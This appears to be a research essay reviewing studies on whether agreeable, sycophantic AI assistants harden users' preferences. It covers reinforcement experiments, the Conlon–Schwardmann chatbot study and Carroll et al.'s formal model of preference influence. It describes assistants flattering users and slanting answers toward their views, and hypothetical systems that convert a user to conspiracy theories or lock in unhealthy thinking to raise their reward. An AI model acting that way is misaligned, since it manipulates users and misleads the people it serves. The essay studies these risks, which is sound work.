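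In the best-known experiment, Verplanck's *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (1955), 17 students held ordinary half-hour conversations with 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, who did not know they were in an experiment. The students counted every statement that began with a phrase like "I think" or "I believe". In the usual sequence, they only counted for the first ten minutes. For the next ten, they either agreed with each opinion or paraphrased it. For the last ten, they either disagreed with each opinion or stayed silent.

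Among the 17 people who had this sequence, the median share of statements that were opinions rose from 32% to 56%, then fell back to 33%. Another seven people got agreement first, then silence, then agreement again, and their share fell during the silence and recovered when the agreement resumed. For all 24, a larger share of their statements were opinions during agreement or paraphrase than in the period before it, although people didn't talk more overall.

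When an assistant mirrors a user, it paraphrases them. In Verplanck's data, paraphrase worked as well as agreement overall but less predictably, producing both the smallest and the largest increases. This is some of the only evidence that compares mirroring with affirmation, and it suggests that an assistant can have an effect without saying "you're right."

The reward explanation predicts that agreement will influence people even if they know it is indiscriminate, and that the effect will fade once the agreement stops. But Verplanck counted opinions and didn't measure how strongly people held them, and people may state opinions more often without being surer of them. Chester Insko came closer to measuring attitudes in 1965, when he telephoned students in Hawaii about a proposed festival and said "good" after some students' favourable answers and other students' unfavourable ones. On a questionnaire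 about a week later, their attitudes leaned towards the side he had rewarded.

Verplanck's numbers are less trustworthy than they look. The students who did the counting knew what result he expected. He rejected "without hesitation" the possibility that they had made up their data, and he also doubted that their expectations had affected how they classified what people said. In 1961, Nathan Azrin and colleagues had their own students repeat the procedure and at first got similar results, but then learned that students had fabricated data. This removes much of the reason for relying on Verplanck's figures, though it doesn't prove that his students fabricated theirs.

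Another criticism is that participants may guess what an experiment is about and respond accordingly. Page (1969) re-examined a procedure in which Arthur and Carolyn Staats had tried to give words a pleasant or unpleasant meaning by pairing them with other words. The participants who showed the effect tended to be those who were aware of the pairings or of the experiment's purpose, and Page concluded that they were responding to cues about what the experimenters wanted. This objection doesn't apply to Verplanck's conversations, because the people in them thought they were talking to a friend. It applies more to experiments with chatbots, where participants know they are being studied and may guess why.

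### Certainty from consensus and repetition

If reward makes the manager state her view more often, the repetition could harden it. Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking Attitude Certainty*, traced the two parts of certainty, clarity and correctness, to different causes. Expressing a view repeatedly made people clearer about what they thought, and learning that others shared it made them surer that it was right. In one of their experiments, students gave their opinion of a new university policy and then heard either that most other students agreed with them or that very few did.

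In a further experiment, clarity and correctness each made people more resistant to a message that argued against their view. So if an agreeable assistant makes people more certain of a view, it may well also make them less open to revising it.

Applying the findings to assistants takes some guesswork, because the students had heard about a majority and an assistant that says "you're right" is a single voice. But people tend to overestimate how common an opinion is after hearing it several times, even when they know the same person is repeating it. Some users may also see an assistant as a summary of what everyone has written, so its agreement might feel like a consensus. If so, affirmation should mainly increase users' sense that their view is correct.

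Mirroring seems more likely to increase clarity. The assistant restates the manager's view in tidier words and invites her to continue, so she states it again. *Values and attitude certainty* reports that when people see an attitude as based on their important values, they feel clearer about it but no more convinced that it is correct. An assistant that tells the manager "Your peace of mind has always come first for you" might therefore make her surer of what she wants without making her any surer that resigning is wise.

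Repetition may also make views more extreme. In experiments by Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), repeatedly expressing an attitude made it more extreme. The researchers had expected this for two reasons. First, people can recall an attitude faster after expressing it repeatedly, and attitudes that come to mind quickly tend to be more extreme. Second, people come to like unfamiliar things better after seeing them many times, and a person who restates her view keeps exposing herself to it.

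However, if repetition hardens views, any assistant that gets the manager to restate hers should harden it, even a balanced one that keeps asking how she feels. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* found similar rises in confidence with sycophantic and objective assistants, which would fit this explanation, although those rises could have many other causes. If repetition is responsible, making an assistant less agreeable would do little good unless the change also gave people fewer reasons to repeat themselves. An experimenter could test this by having some people write down their view several times without an assistant.

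### Preferences with no fact behind them

The rule behind 2-4-6 is a fact, and so is the manager's chance of finding a better job. How much she should value security is not a fact of this kind, and someone who prefers green to blue isn't making a claim that could be false. An endorsement can't double the odds that a pure taste is right, because a pure taste can't be right or wrong. If agreement hardened people's views only because they treated it as evidence, it would not change their pure tastes.

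Few of the preferences people bring to assistants are that pure. "I'd be happier in the country" expresses a taste but also includes a forecast, and agreement can inflate people's confidence in a forecast. People are also sometimes unsure what they want now. If the assistant tells the manager "It sounds as though you've already decided", she may think she has learned something about herself. But the assistant based the remark on what she told it, so she would be treating her own words as independent evidence, much as participants did with examples chosen to fit their guesses.

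Batista and Griffiths accept that matching what the user already thinks is often correct in creative work. A person choosing colours for a poster may just want more ideas in the style she likes. Batista and Griffiths are more concerned about tasks between creation and fact-finding, like the manager's question. When users seek a second opinion or check a social norm, for example, they want an independent view and don't get one.

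Reward and repetition work on matters of taste as well as matters of fact. Verplanck's conversations ranged from Marxism to the pianist Liberace, and a person can become clearer about liking Liberace even though there is no correct answer about whether to like him. Consensus probably has less influence on tastes, since most people accept that tastes differ, though many people worry about having bad taste in music or clothes.

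The case that agreement hardens views is strongest for the beliefs behind a preference and weaker for basic values. For basic values, it has to rely on reward, where the classic data are doubtful, or on repetition, which doesn't require agreement. The case for deference is roughly the opposite, stronger for basic values than for beliefs. An assistant could therefore accept how much the manager values peace of mind while questioning her estimate of the job market, and supporters of either case wouldn't have much to object to.

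### When agreement goes too far

All of these explanations suggest that more agreement should harden views more, or at least no less. Research on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict suggests that this stops being true when the agreement becomes extreme. *Paradoxical thinking as a new avenue of intervention to promote peace* (Hameiri, Porat and colleagues, 2014) tested messages that took beliefs supporting the conflict to an extreme. According to Business Insider's *Scientists say there's a surprising way to change people's political views*, the participants were 161 Israeli Jews, about 60% of them on the political right. Over several months before the 2013 election, some repeatedly watched short clips presenting the conflict as a positive experience at the root of Jewish identity. The others watched clips about tourism in Israel.

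The people who saw the exaggerated clips became more conciliatory, especially those in the political centre and on the right. They also reported voting more for parties that favoured a peaceful resolution, and they were still more conciliatory than the other group a year later. Reported votes may differ from actual ones, and 161 people is not a large sample, but a later field experiment found something similar. In *Moderating attitudes in times of violence through paradoxical thinking intervention*, hawkish participants became less attached to attitudes that supported the conflict, even during ongoing violence. They didn't know the messages were connected to the questionnaires they filled in, so they were less likely to be trying to please the researchers.

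Yount describes the method in *Paradoxical Thinking* as agreeing with people to such an extreme that the absurdity shocks them into reconsidering. Hameiri, Nabet and colleagues note in *Paradoxical Thinking as a Conflict-Resolution Intervention* that it works especially well on people who are adamant in their views, the same people one would expect further agreement to harden most.

The clips probably worked because they extended viewers' beliefs to a conclusion the viewers disliked. An assistant could do the same to the manager by writing, "Of course you should go. Nobody should spend one more day in a job they dread, whatever they have in the bank." She might then argue for caution. "You're right to go" goes no further than what she already thinks, so it gives her nothing to argue with.

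A brain-imaging study, *The paradoxical brain*, found that exaggerated messages of this kind also increased people's sense of threat to their identity. Ordinary sycophancy does the reverse, since it protects the image users want to keep of themselves. Agreement may therefore harden a view while the user still recognises it as her own, and moderate it once the agreement is so exaggerated that she doesn't. The 2014 study can't show where that change happens, because it compared exaggerated agreement with tourism clips and not with milder agreement. Assistants probably rarely exaggerate that much, since an answer that makes users uneasy about who they are is unlikely to earn high ratings in training.

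## The case that users discount agreement and respond to information

Regular users have had many chances to learn that assistants agree too readily. According to a third view of deference, they expect some flattery, discount it, and respond to the rest of the answer. The economists Conlon and Schwardmann support this view with a mathematical model and the largest experiment so far on how sycophantic advice affects choices.

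### Subtracting the slant

Their model has two users who lean in opposite directions and an assistant with some evidence of its own. The assistant reports that evidence to each user, shifted by a fixed amount towards what that user already thinks.

Suppose the manager rates the case for resigning at +10, where positive numbers favour leaving, and a colleague in the same position rates it at −10. The assistant's evidence supports a rating of +2, but it shifts each answer 6 points toward the user's view, so it tells the manager +8 and the colleague −4. Both expect this shift and correct for it, so both arrive at +2. If they give this equal weight with their original ratings, the manager ends at +6 and the colleague at −4. The gap between them halves from 20 to 10, even though the assistant favoured each user's side.

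The general formula is:

change in gap = *w* × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − initial gap]

Here *w* is the weight that users give to the assistant's evidence, one half in the example. When users correctly estimate the slant, it drops out of the formula, and a very sycophantic assistant brings them together as much as an honest one. Only unexpected slant changes the result. If the assistant shifts its answers by 12 points and the two users still subtract 6, they end at +9 and −7, a gap of 16. Naive users who subtract nothing from a 6-point shift end at the same positions.

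Even the naive pair finish closer together than they started. The unexpected slant would drive them apart only if it exceeded half the initial gap, which is 10 points here.

Users can subtract flattery from an assistant's answers only if those answers still vary with the evidence, which they wouldn't if the assistant endorsed every plan in the same tone. In the model, users also learn less when flattery is unpredictable, because a user who can't tell how much of an answer is flattery gives the whole answer less weight.

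### An experiment with thirty decisions

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults, each of whom made ten decisions from a set of thirty. They took the tasks from an earlier economics study, which kept them from choosing tasks that favored a particular result. For example, participants chose how many dull counting jobs to take on at 25 cents each, decided how much of a contest winner's prize to give the loser, and predicted what a company would earn next year.

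After reading about a task, participants clicked a button to show which way they leaned. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to decide without a chat or to talk for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. Both ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, but one had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each chat opened with a prewritten message from the participant, which they could edit, stating their leaning.

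To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments relevant to the tasks and had another AI model mark which ones came up in each conversation. Arguments for the participant's leaning made up 62% of those the ordinary chatbot raised, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

Without a chat, people who had leaned opposite ways made choices about one standard deviation apart (a measure of how much people's choices on a task vary). The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and each group accounted for roughly half of the narrowing. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about as wide as with no chat, so the extra sycophancy cancelled the convergence but did not drive people further apart.

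One conversation shows how an agreeable chatbot can still inform someone. A participant was leaning towards taking many counting jobs. The chatbot calculated that twenty jobs would pay $5 for perhaps 20 to 40 minutes of work, and warned that they might drag. When the participant suggested treating the counting as a game, it replied "I love that". The participant chose ten of a possible twenty jobs.

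The 0.22 figure probably overstates the effect somewhat. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and in those tasks a chat that merely made people's choices more erratic would narrow the gap, because someone already at one end can only move inwards. When the researchers replaced these choices with participants' certainty about which option was better, the narrowing fell to 0.13 but remained statistically significant.

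The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. In the one task where the gap widened with marginal significance, people stated how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, which is about as close to pure taste as any of the tasks. One such result among 30 tasks could easily be chance. Across the moral tasks, the narrowing was too small to distinguish from zero, but it also didn't differ significantly from the narrowing in the other tasks.

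Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Most of those who predicted a narrower gap thought that flattery would backfire, so that more of it would bring people closer together, which is the reverse of what happened. The survey drew attention to sycophancy before asking for predictions, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that this may have exaggerated the experts' error.

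### Whether assistants will become more sycophantic

If users allow only for the flattery they are used to, companies could still mislead them by steadily adding more. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs of this by sending the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

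Participants didn't seem to want more flattery either. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, though that difference was only marginally significant. They also didn't prefer to consult a chatbot on the tasks where it brought people together least.

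These comparisons show the effect of adding flattery but not of removing it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tested both with 200 people who discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. They rated two sycophantic assistants about the same as an ordinary one. They were less satisfied with an assistant instructed to put accuracy before agreement (3.8 out of 5, against 4.4 for the ordinary one) and trusted it less (3.7 against 4.3). Its tone may also have differed, so people may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. Still, a company appears to gain little by making its assistant more sycophantic, and it may lose some of its users' satisfaction and trust by making it less so.

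Companies might also have a reason to supply sycophancy even if nobody enjoys it. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) cite the experiment without disputing it and model a company that advertises how reliable its assistant is at, say, mathematics. A user then asks about something else, where the assistant may be less reliable, and the company wants it to look as good as advertised. In the model, the user knows how the company has set the assistant to report its findings, and nobody rewards agreement.

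If users check every answer equally often, the company does best to have the assistant exaggerate. Well-informed sources depart boldly from what people expect, so bold answers make the assistant look well informed. But people may check surprising answers more often. The manager might look up a claim that job searches in her field take nine months, but not a claim that she will find a job soon. Checks tend to expose a less reliable assistant, so if users concentrate them heavily enough on surprising answers, the company does better to have the assistant move some answers towards what the user already believes.

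Cheng and Reshidi assume these checking habits and don't measure them. But if they are right, a company can have a reason to slant its assistant even when users fully understand the slant.

### Why choices converged

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chats made people's choices converge mainly by informing them. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after an ordinary chat than without one. Choices also converged more when the chatbot mentioned more checkable facts. The balance of arguments predicted convergence better than how much the chatbot agreed with people, and flattery predicted it least. This fits Batista and Griffiths's finding that praise did less harm than the choice of examples.

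Conlon and Schwardmann also considered several other explanations. Longer chats didn't bring people closer together, which suggests that having more time to think didn't cause the convergence. The number of questions the chatbot asked made no difference either. Opposing arguments had no more influence than supporting ones, and flattery didn't seem to make criticism easier to accept. These are correlations within the chats, so they can't fully rule out any of the explanations.

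There is less evidence that users discount flattery than that they learn from the chats. Convergence alone doesn't show discounting, since even the naive pair converge in the model. The best evidence is how the arguments related to people's choices. Each additional supporting argument went with a gap about 0.32 standard deviations wider, and each opposing one with a gap about 0.24 narrower. The chatbot mostly raised supporting arguments, so it should have driven people apart if they had simply added the arguments up. Instead it brought them together, as though they had allowed for the excess of supporting arguments. Another possibility is that participants who were already wavering led the chatbot to raise more opposing arguments.

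Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, but by only 0.10 among everyone else. They suggest that regular users have learned how much to discount a chatbot's answers. In their model, though, people who discount one chatbot's answers more also discount another's more, so regular users should have had the same advantage with the more sycophantic chatbot. Instead, the gap narrowed by a negligible 0.03 in both groups.

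A simpler explanation may be that regular users give AI advice more weight. They rated the chats considerably more useful than other people did. In the model, extra weight brings people closer together when the advice moves them towards the middle overall. The extra weight makes no difference when the effects of the information and the unexpected flattery cancel out, as they roughly did with the more sycophantic chatbot. The estimates are imprecise, so this alternative doesn't refute the discounting explanation, but it weakens one of the main pieces of evidence for it. A more direct test would be to tell half the participants beforehand how often the chatbot sides with its users.

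Users may also find it hard to learn how much to discount an assistant's agreement. Cheng and Reshidi cite work by Gentzkow and colleagues on people who judge a source by how well it agrees with their own reasoning. If that reasoning is even slightly biased, these people come to trust like-minded sources too much. Someone who judged assistants this way would mistake an agreeable one for an accurate one, even after long experience.

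People who notice flattery don't always discount it. Chandra and colleagues report that Eugene Torres eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy, but his delusions kept growing. They also cite studies in which some users became more sceptical once they noticed sycophancy, while others accepted it. One of those who accepted it described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

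Their simulated user also had a harder task than correcting for a slant, because when the chatbot chose which true facts to report, she had to guess what it had left out.

### Certainty rose as well

After each decision, participants said how certain they were that the best choice for them was close to the one they had made. They also said how certain they were that it lay on one side of a cutoff, for example that they should send a stranger more than $1.50. The researchers used this second answer to calculate whether people who had leaned opposite ways became surer of opposite sides. The table gives each chatbot's effects compared with no chat, in standard deviations.

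| Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Certainty about the final choice, in tasks without a correct answer | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Gap in confidence about the initial leaning | −0.07 | +0.12 |

The ordinary chatbot therefore made people's choices less divided but left them more certain of those choices. That added certainty may be justified, because good information should make people more certain. The more sycophantic chatbot's effect is harder to defend. It mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often, yet in tasks without a correct answer it made people more certain than the ordinary chatbot did. It also made them surer of the side they had started on, so their views hardened even though their choices moved no further apart.

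The decoding model does not explain this extra certainty. In the model, how much more certain a user becomes depends on how reliable she thinks the advice is, not on whether it favours her. Real users seem to have taken some of their confidence from the support itself. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* found a related pattern in which people's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant but in only 3.6% of those with the ordinary one.

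### Settled preferences

Unlike the manager, who has dreaded going to work for a year, most participants probably had no settled preference to harden. They read about an unfamiliar problem, clicked the option they leaned toward, and chose a few minutes later, often with no more than a few dollars at stake.

In the model, people who are more certain of their starting view give the assistant's evidence less weight. If the manager and her colleague gave it a weight of one-tenth instead of one-half, an assistant with the slant they expected would narrow the gap between them only from 20 to 18. Unexpected flattery would also move them less. The model therefore predicts that an agreeable assistant would barely change a settled preference in either direction, but the experiment provides little evidence on whether this is true.

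Participants also had something to learn in many of the tasks, such as how tax brackets work or what a hint about a coin toss is worth. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how agreement affects the manager's estimate of the job market than to how it affects her basic values. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that validation may have stronger effects on choices tied to people's identities, and cite studies of political attitudes and personal conflicts as suggestive evidence.

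## What should count as leaving a preference alone

Defenders and critics of deference could agree on every result so far and still disagree about whether an agreeable assistant changes people, because they may compare it with different things. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot left people about as divided as they would have been with no chat, but more divided than the ordinary chatbot did.

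The office manager's view might also have changed that week if she had never talked to the assistant, after a bad meeting or an evening spent going over her bank statements. To know what effect the assistant had, we need to know what she would have come to want without it.

### A model of preferences that change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) expressed this idea mathematically by adapting the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step to earn rewards. The usual version scores what happens by one fixed rule, but in theirs the scores come from a person whose standards can change, partly because of what the system does.

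| Symbol | Meaning | For the manager |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | The state of the world | Her job and her four months of savings |
| *a* | The AI's action | "You're right to go" |
| θ | Her cognitive state: anything in her mind that affects how she evaluates things | Her leaning, her dread, her 60% estimate of finding a better job |
| *R*<sub>θ</sub> | Her reward function: the score she would give an action while in state θ | How much she likes that answer |
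| *T* | How likely each new state of the world and of her mind is after an action | The chance that the answer makes her surer |

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. Carroll and colleagues assume that one of the available policies is inaction, π<sub>noop</sub>, under which the system does nothing at every step. The inaction baseline is the course that θ takes under this policy. Chance events affect that course, so the baseline is really a set of possible courses with a probability for each. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

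P(θ<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>, …, θ<sub>H−1</sub> | π) ≠ P(θ<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>, …, θ<sub>H−1</sub> | π<sub>noop</sub>)

Here *H* is the number of steps. The definition covers changes for better or worse, whatever the system's objective. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. Its reward wouldn't depend on anyone's preferences, but its random actions could still change them.

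### Agreement is an action

When an assistant defers to a user by saying "You're right to go," it is taking an action. Anyone who calls deference neutral therefore has to show that it has the same effect as inaction.

Suppose that, left alone, the manager had a 40% chance of changing her mind within a month and no longer wanting to resign. After the assistant agrees with her, the chance falls to 20%. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, the agreement has influenced her because it halved her chance of changing her mind, even though she wanted to resign both before and after the conversation.

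This argument doesn't show that agreement makes preferences firmer. Perhaps her chance would still be 40%, in which case defenders of deference would be right about her. Setting out both sides and challenging her are also actions, and they need the same test.

The test also depends on what θ includes. If θ included only which option she prefers, an assistant could make her far more certain and the test would miss that influence. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that people can strengthen or weaken a belief in response to an AI without changing their stance. So θ also has to include how extreme her preference is, how certain she is of it, and how open she is to alternatives.

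Carroll and colleagues leave open whether a change of belief should count as a change in preferences. They think it would be strange to call a pure change of belief a change in someone's reward function, but note that current methods for learning what people want can't cleanly separate the two. Leaving beliefs out would make the test much easier for an agreeable assistant to pass. The assistant could raise the manager's estimate of her chances from 60% to 90% and still be counted as having no influence, even though the case for hardening is strongest for beliefs of this kind.

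Asking users whether an assistant has affected them is a poor substitute for the comparison. In the *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) experiment, an assistant that drew on personal context changed people's decisions without meaningfully changing how they rated the assistant. They reported feeling more influenced, but recognising the influence didn't seem to help them resist it.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

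Even a complete record of how someone's preferences changed isn't enough to judge whether the change was good, because the person may judge it differently before and after. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either show him some, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100, even for times when he might have become a believer, but as a believer he scores it at +100.

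Suppose, for simplicity, that natural Bob scores being left alone at 0. If the system shows him conspiracy theories for ten steps, the total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose scores count | Total over ten steps |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |

If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that time, converting him gives a positive total from the third step, when the scores add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment.

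If the final Bob does all the scoring, converting him becomes worthwhile after a single step. Training assistants on human ratings resembles this case, because raters judge an answer after reading it. The answer can therefore score highly by changing their judgement, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may partly arise this way. The comparison is loose, because a rater who enjoys a compliment has changed much less than Bob. But it shows why a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that an assistant left her preferences alone.

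### Holding people to what they first wanted

One remedy is to score every outcome by the person's initial preferences. The system would then gain nothing by changing Bob's preferences, and would leave them alone.

But suppose Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system first learns his preferences. The best policy by his initial scores is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him back if something else makes him doubt them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, a term they borrowed from writing about the values of whole societies and applied to one person's interactions with an AI.

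Their therapy-chatbot case is closer to how people use assistants. Developers learn what a user called Charlie currently values, then train a chatbot on simulated conversations to satisfy those values over the long term. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Asking Charlie again later may not help, because the chatbot may have kept him in a state of mind in which he gives the same answers.

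An assistant that treated the manager's opening message as its standard would behave similarly. If she began to hesitate ten messages later, it would resist her second thoughts by reminding her how much she dreads going in. Another deferential assistant, one that agrees with whatever she says at the moment, would agree with her hesitation.

Researchers studying the side effects of AI systems had met the same difficulty with physical environments. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that penalising a system for every departure from the starting state can mean penalising it for the movement of a clock's hands. According to *Low impact agency* (2023), such a penalty also gives the system a reason to restore that state, undoing changes that other people made.

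An assistant scored by a person's initial preferences can even push the person away from those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. Judged by his initial preferences, the assistant does best if it urges him to write. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and scores every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

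### Four objectives and what each gives up

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that an AI system might pursue when preferences can change. All eight either risked undesirable influence or were too cautious to be very useful. Four of them are most relevant to what it means to leave a preference alone.

| Objective | How it judges the AI's actions | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | By the preferences the person started with | Room for the person to change, and possibly the satisfaction of their later self |
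| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had at each step under inaction | Any improvement on the course they would have taken anyway |
| Constrained | By the person's preferences at each step, but allowing only policies that keep those preferences on their natural course | All influence, including help the person would welcome |
| Unambiguously desirable | By every state of mind the person could reach, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Any help that even one of those possible selves would reject |

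The natural-shifts objective fixes part of Charlie's problem. If he would have begun questioning his habits of thought after six months without the chatbot, the scores from that point on reflect his doubts, and the objective no longer rewards the chatbot for encouraging the habits. It rewards this as much as before if he would never have questioned them. The objective also doesn't prevent influence. Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet if left alone, so the objective still favours urging him into a life he dislikes.

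The constrained objective does prevent influence. It is the closest of the four to what people usually mean by leaving someone's preferences alone, and it shows how demanding that idea is. If beliefs count as part of θ, the assistant couldn't tell the manager anything about the job market that would change her mind, or say "You're right to go" if hearing that would make her surer. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction was the only policy that qualified. The constraint would also defeat much of the purpose of a therapy chatbot, which is meant to change its users.

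The last objective allows influence if no possible self objects. In symbols, a policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every θ,

where EU<sub>θ</sub> is the total score that a person in state θ would expect to give. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. An assistant could warn the manager that four months of savings may not cover a job search if all her possible selves would rather know. One possible self who would rather not hear it is enough to rule the warning out. Inaction always passes this test, and often nothing else does. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

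### The same numbers with a different story

Influence in this sense isn't necessarily wrong. Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, though she doesn't want it to. If it does, she becomes energised and then wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Her case has the same states, actions and scores as Bob's. Many people who object to converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana, so something outside the mathematics must explain the difference.

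L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges themselves better off. Richard Pettigrew replied in 2022 that a manipulative nudge could produce that judgement, and proposed that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Requiring every possible self to approve extends Pettigrew's idea to long series of actions. Diana's nudge fails this requirement because she objects beforehand.

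Another approach is to ask people what kinds of change they would accept. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates permissible preference change from manipulation and stresses that people have preferences about how their preferences change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such preferences only indirectly.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at the cause of the change instead. If someone's later choices differ because they have thought it through, an AI should probably follow the later ones, but it might do better to ignore some other changes. On this approach, it matters whether the manager grew surer because she learned something or because the assistant kept agreeing.

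But learning doesn't explain every change worth respecting. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that people also change their values on purpose, for example by practising an art form in order to appreciate it better. To separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, we first need to know which changes the assistant caused, and that depends on what counts as the assistant doing nothing.

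### What doing nothing could mean

Inaction is easy to picture for a robot, which can stand still, but it could mean several things for an assistant when a user has just asked it a question. Suppose the manager is 80% sure about resigning after a month of talking to an agreeable assistant. This figure, like the others in this table, is invented but plausible.

| What she does instead | How sure she is after a month | What the agreeable assistant seems to have done |
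|---|---|---|
| Broods without any assistant | 70% | Made her surer |
| Types out her reasons to an assistant that never replies | 80% | Nothing |
| Searches for "signs you should quit" and reads the results | 90% | Made her less sure |
| Talks to a candid friend | 55% | Made her much surer |

The silent assistant differs from no assistant because people become clearer about a view when they express it repeatedly, whether or not anyone answers. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) draws the same distinction for AI systems in general. An early proposal defined the baseline as a world where the system was never deployed, while later work used one where the system is present but does nothing. These baselines differ because a system's presence alone can influence what happens.

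Lindner and colleagues also point out that doing nothing can be dangerous. A system that stops acting while driving a car on a highway will probably crash. An assistant that went silent halfway through a conversation with someone in distress wouldn't be leaving that person alone in any useful sense.

The comparison also needs a starting time. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes a baseline in which the system has done nothing since the beginning from a stepwise baseline, in which it skips only its latest action. If each of twenty agreeable messages makes the manager one point surer, the stepwise baseline shows twenty small effects, and the baseline from the beginning shows one effect of twenty points. The baseline from the beginning measures hardening better but is a bad target for training. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded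 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The robot then puts the vase back, because the vase would have fallen if the robot had done nothing. An assistant trained to keep users near their baseline might similarly correct the manager's estimate of the job market and then talk her back into her old confidence.

Researchers have had much the same argument about whether social media platforms amplify certain posts. *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) argues that no baseline is universally correct or neutral. Researchers can compare a platform's feed with a chronological feed, random posts or an earlier version of the feed, and the paper recommends using several baselines. Carroll and colleagues faced this choice in their clickbait example, where they treated ordinary news as the default and called the decision somewhat arbitrary.

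Stray and colleagues raise two further problems that apply to assistants. First, users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a new feed, so a measurement after one session could miss much of the effect. Second, people in a comparison group still talk to people outside it. If the manager's candid friend had asked an assistant what to tell her, even the group without assistants would no longer show what people would want if assistants didn't exist.

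### Whether the baseline deserves any authority

The manager's preferences would be no freer of outside influence under inaction than after a chat. Recruiters' advertisements, her employer's messages and other people's posts about quitting would still have shaped them. *Conservative Agency* observes that each baseline makes an assumption about what is already well arranged. In the manager's case, the starting-state baseline assumes that she already wants the right things, and the inaction baseline assumes that she will come to want them if the assistant does nothing.

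Sometimes neither assumption is reasonable. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that a no-intervention baseline helps to limit manipulation, but say it is inadequate when a person's existing course reflects discrimination, addiction or violence. For example, a woman's controlling partner may have taught her to put his wishes first. If she would have kept doing so without an assistant, one that agrees with her might appear to have no influence on her preferences. Few people would call it a good assistant, although it would be neutral by Carroll and colleagues' definition.

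This is a strong objection to using the baseline as a standard for what people ought to want, but it is much weaker against using the baseline to measure what an assistant contributed. A doctor can compare patients on a drug with untreated patients without assuming that being untreated is good for them.

Carroll and colleagues defend the baseline for roughly this limited purpose. They concede that inaction is hard to define in practice, but think the idea still helps in analysing how AI systems behave, and note that other researchers have approximated it. They add that developers should be more careful about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. This advice is sensible, but it gives developers little help in choosing between an agreeable answer and a candid one, because either could be the cautious choice.

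### Choosing a baseline to suit the purpose

Kanwal and Tran keep the comparison but don't require it to be with inaction. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and think the objective that requires every self to approve would often recommend doing nothing. Designers would instead choose a reference policy to suit the context, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. At each step, they would measure the distance between the user's expected preferences under the AI and under the reference policy. That distance must never exceed a set maximum, and the sum over all steps must not exceed an influence budget. A shift of 2 points that lasts for ten steps would use 20 points of the budget.

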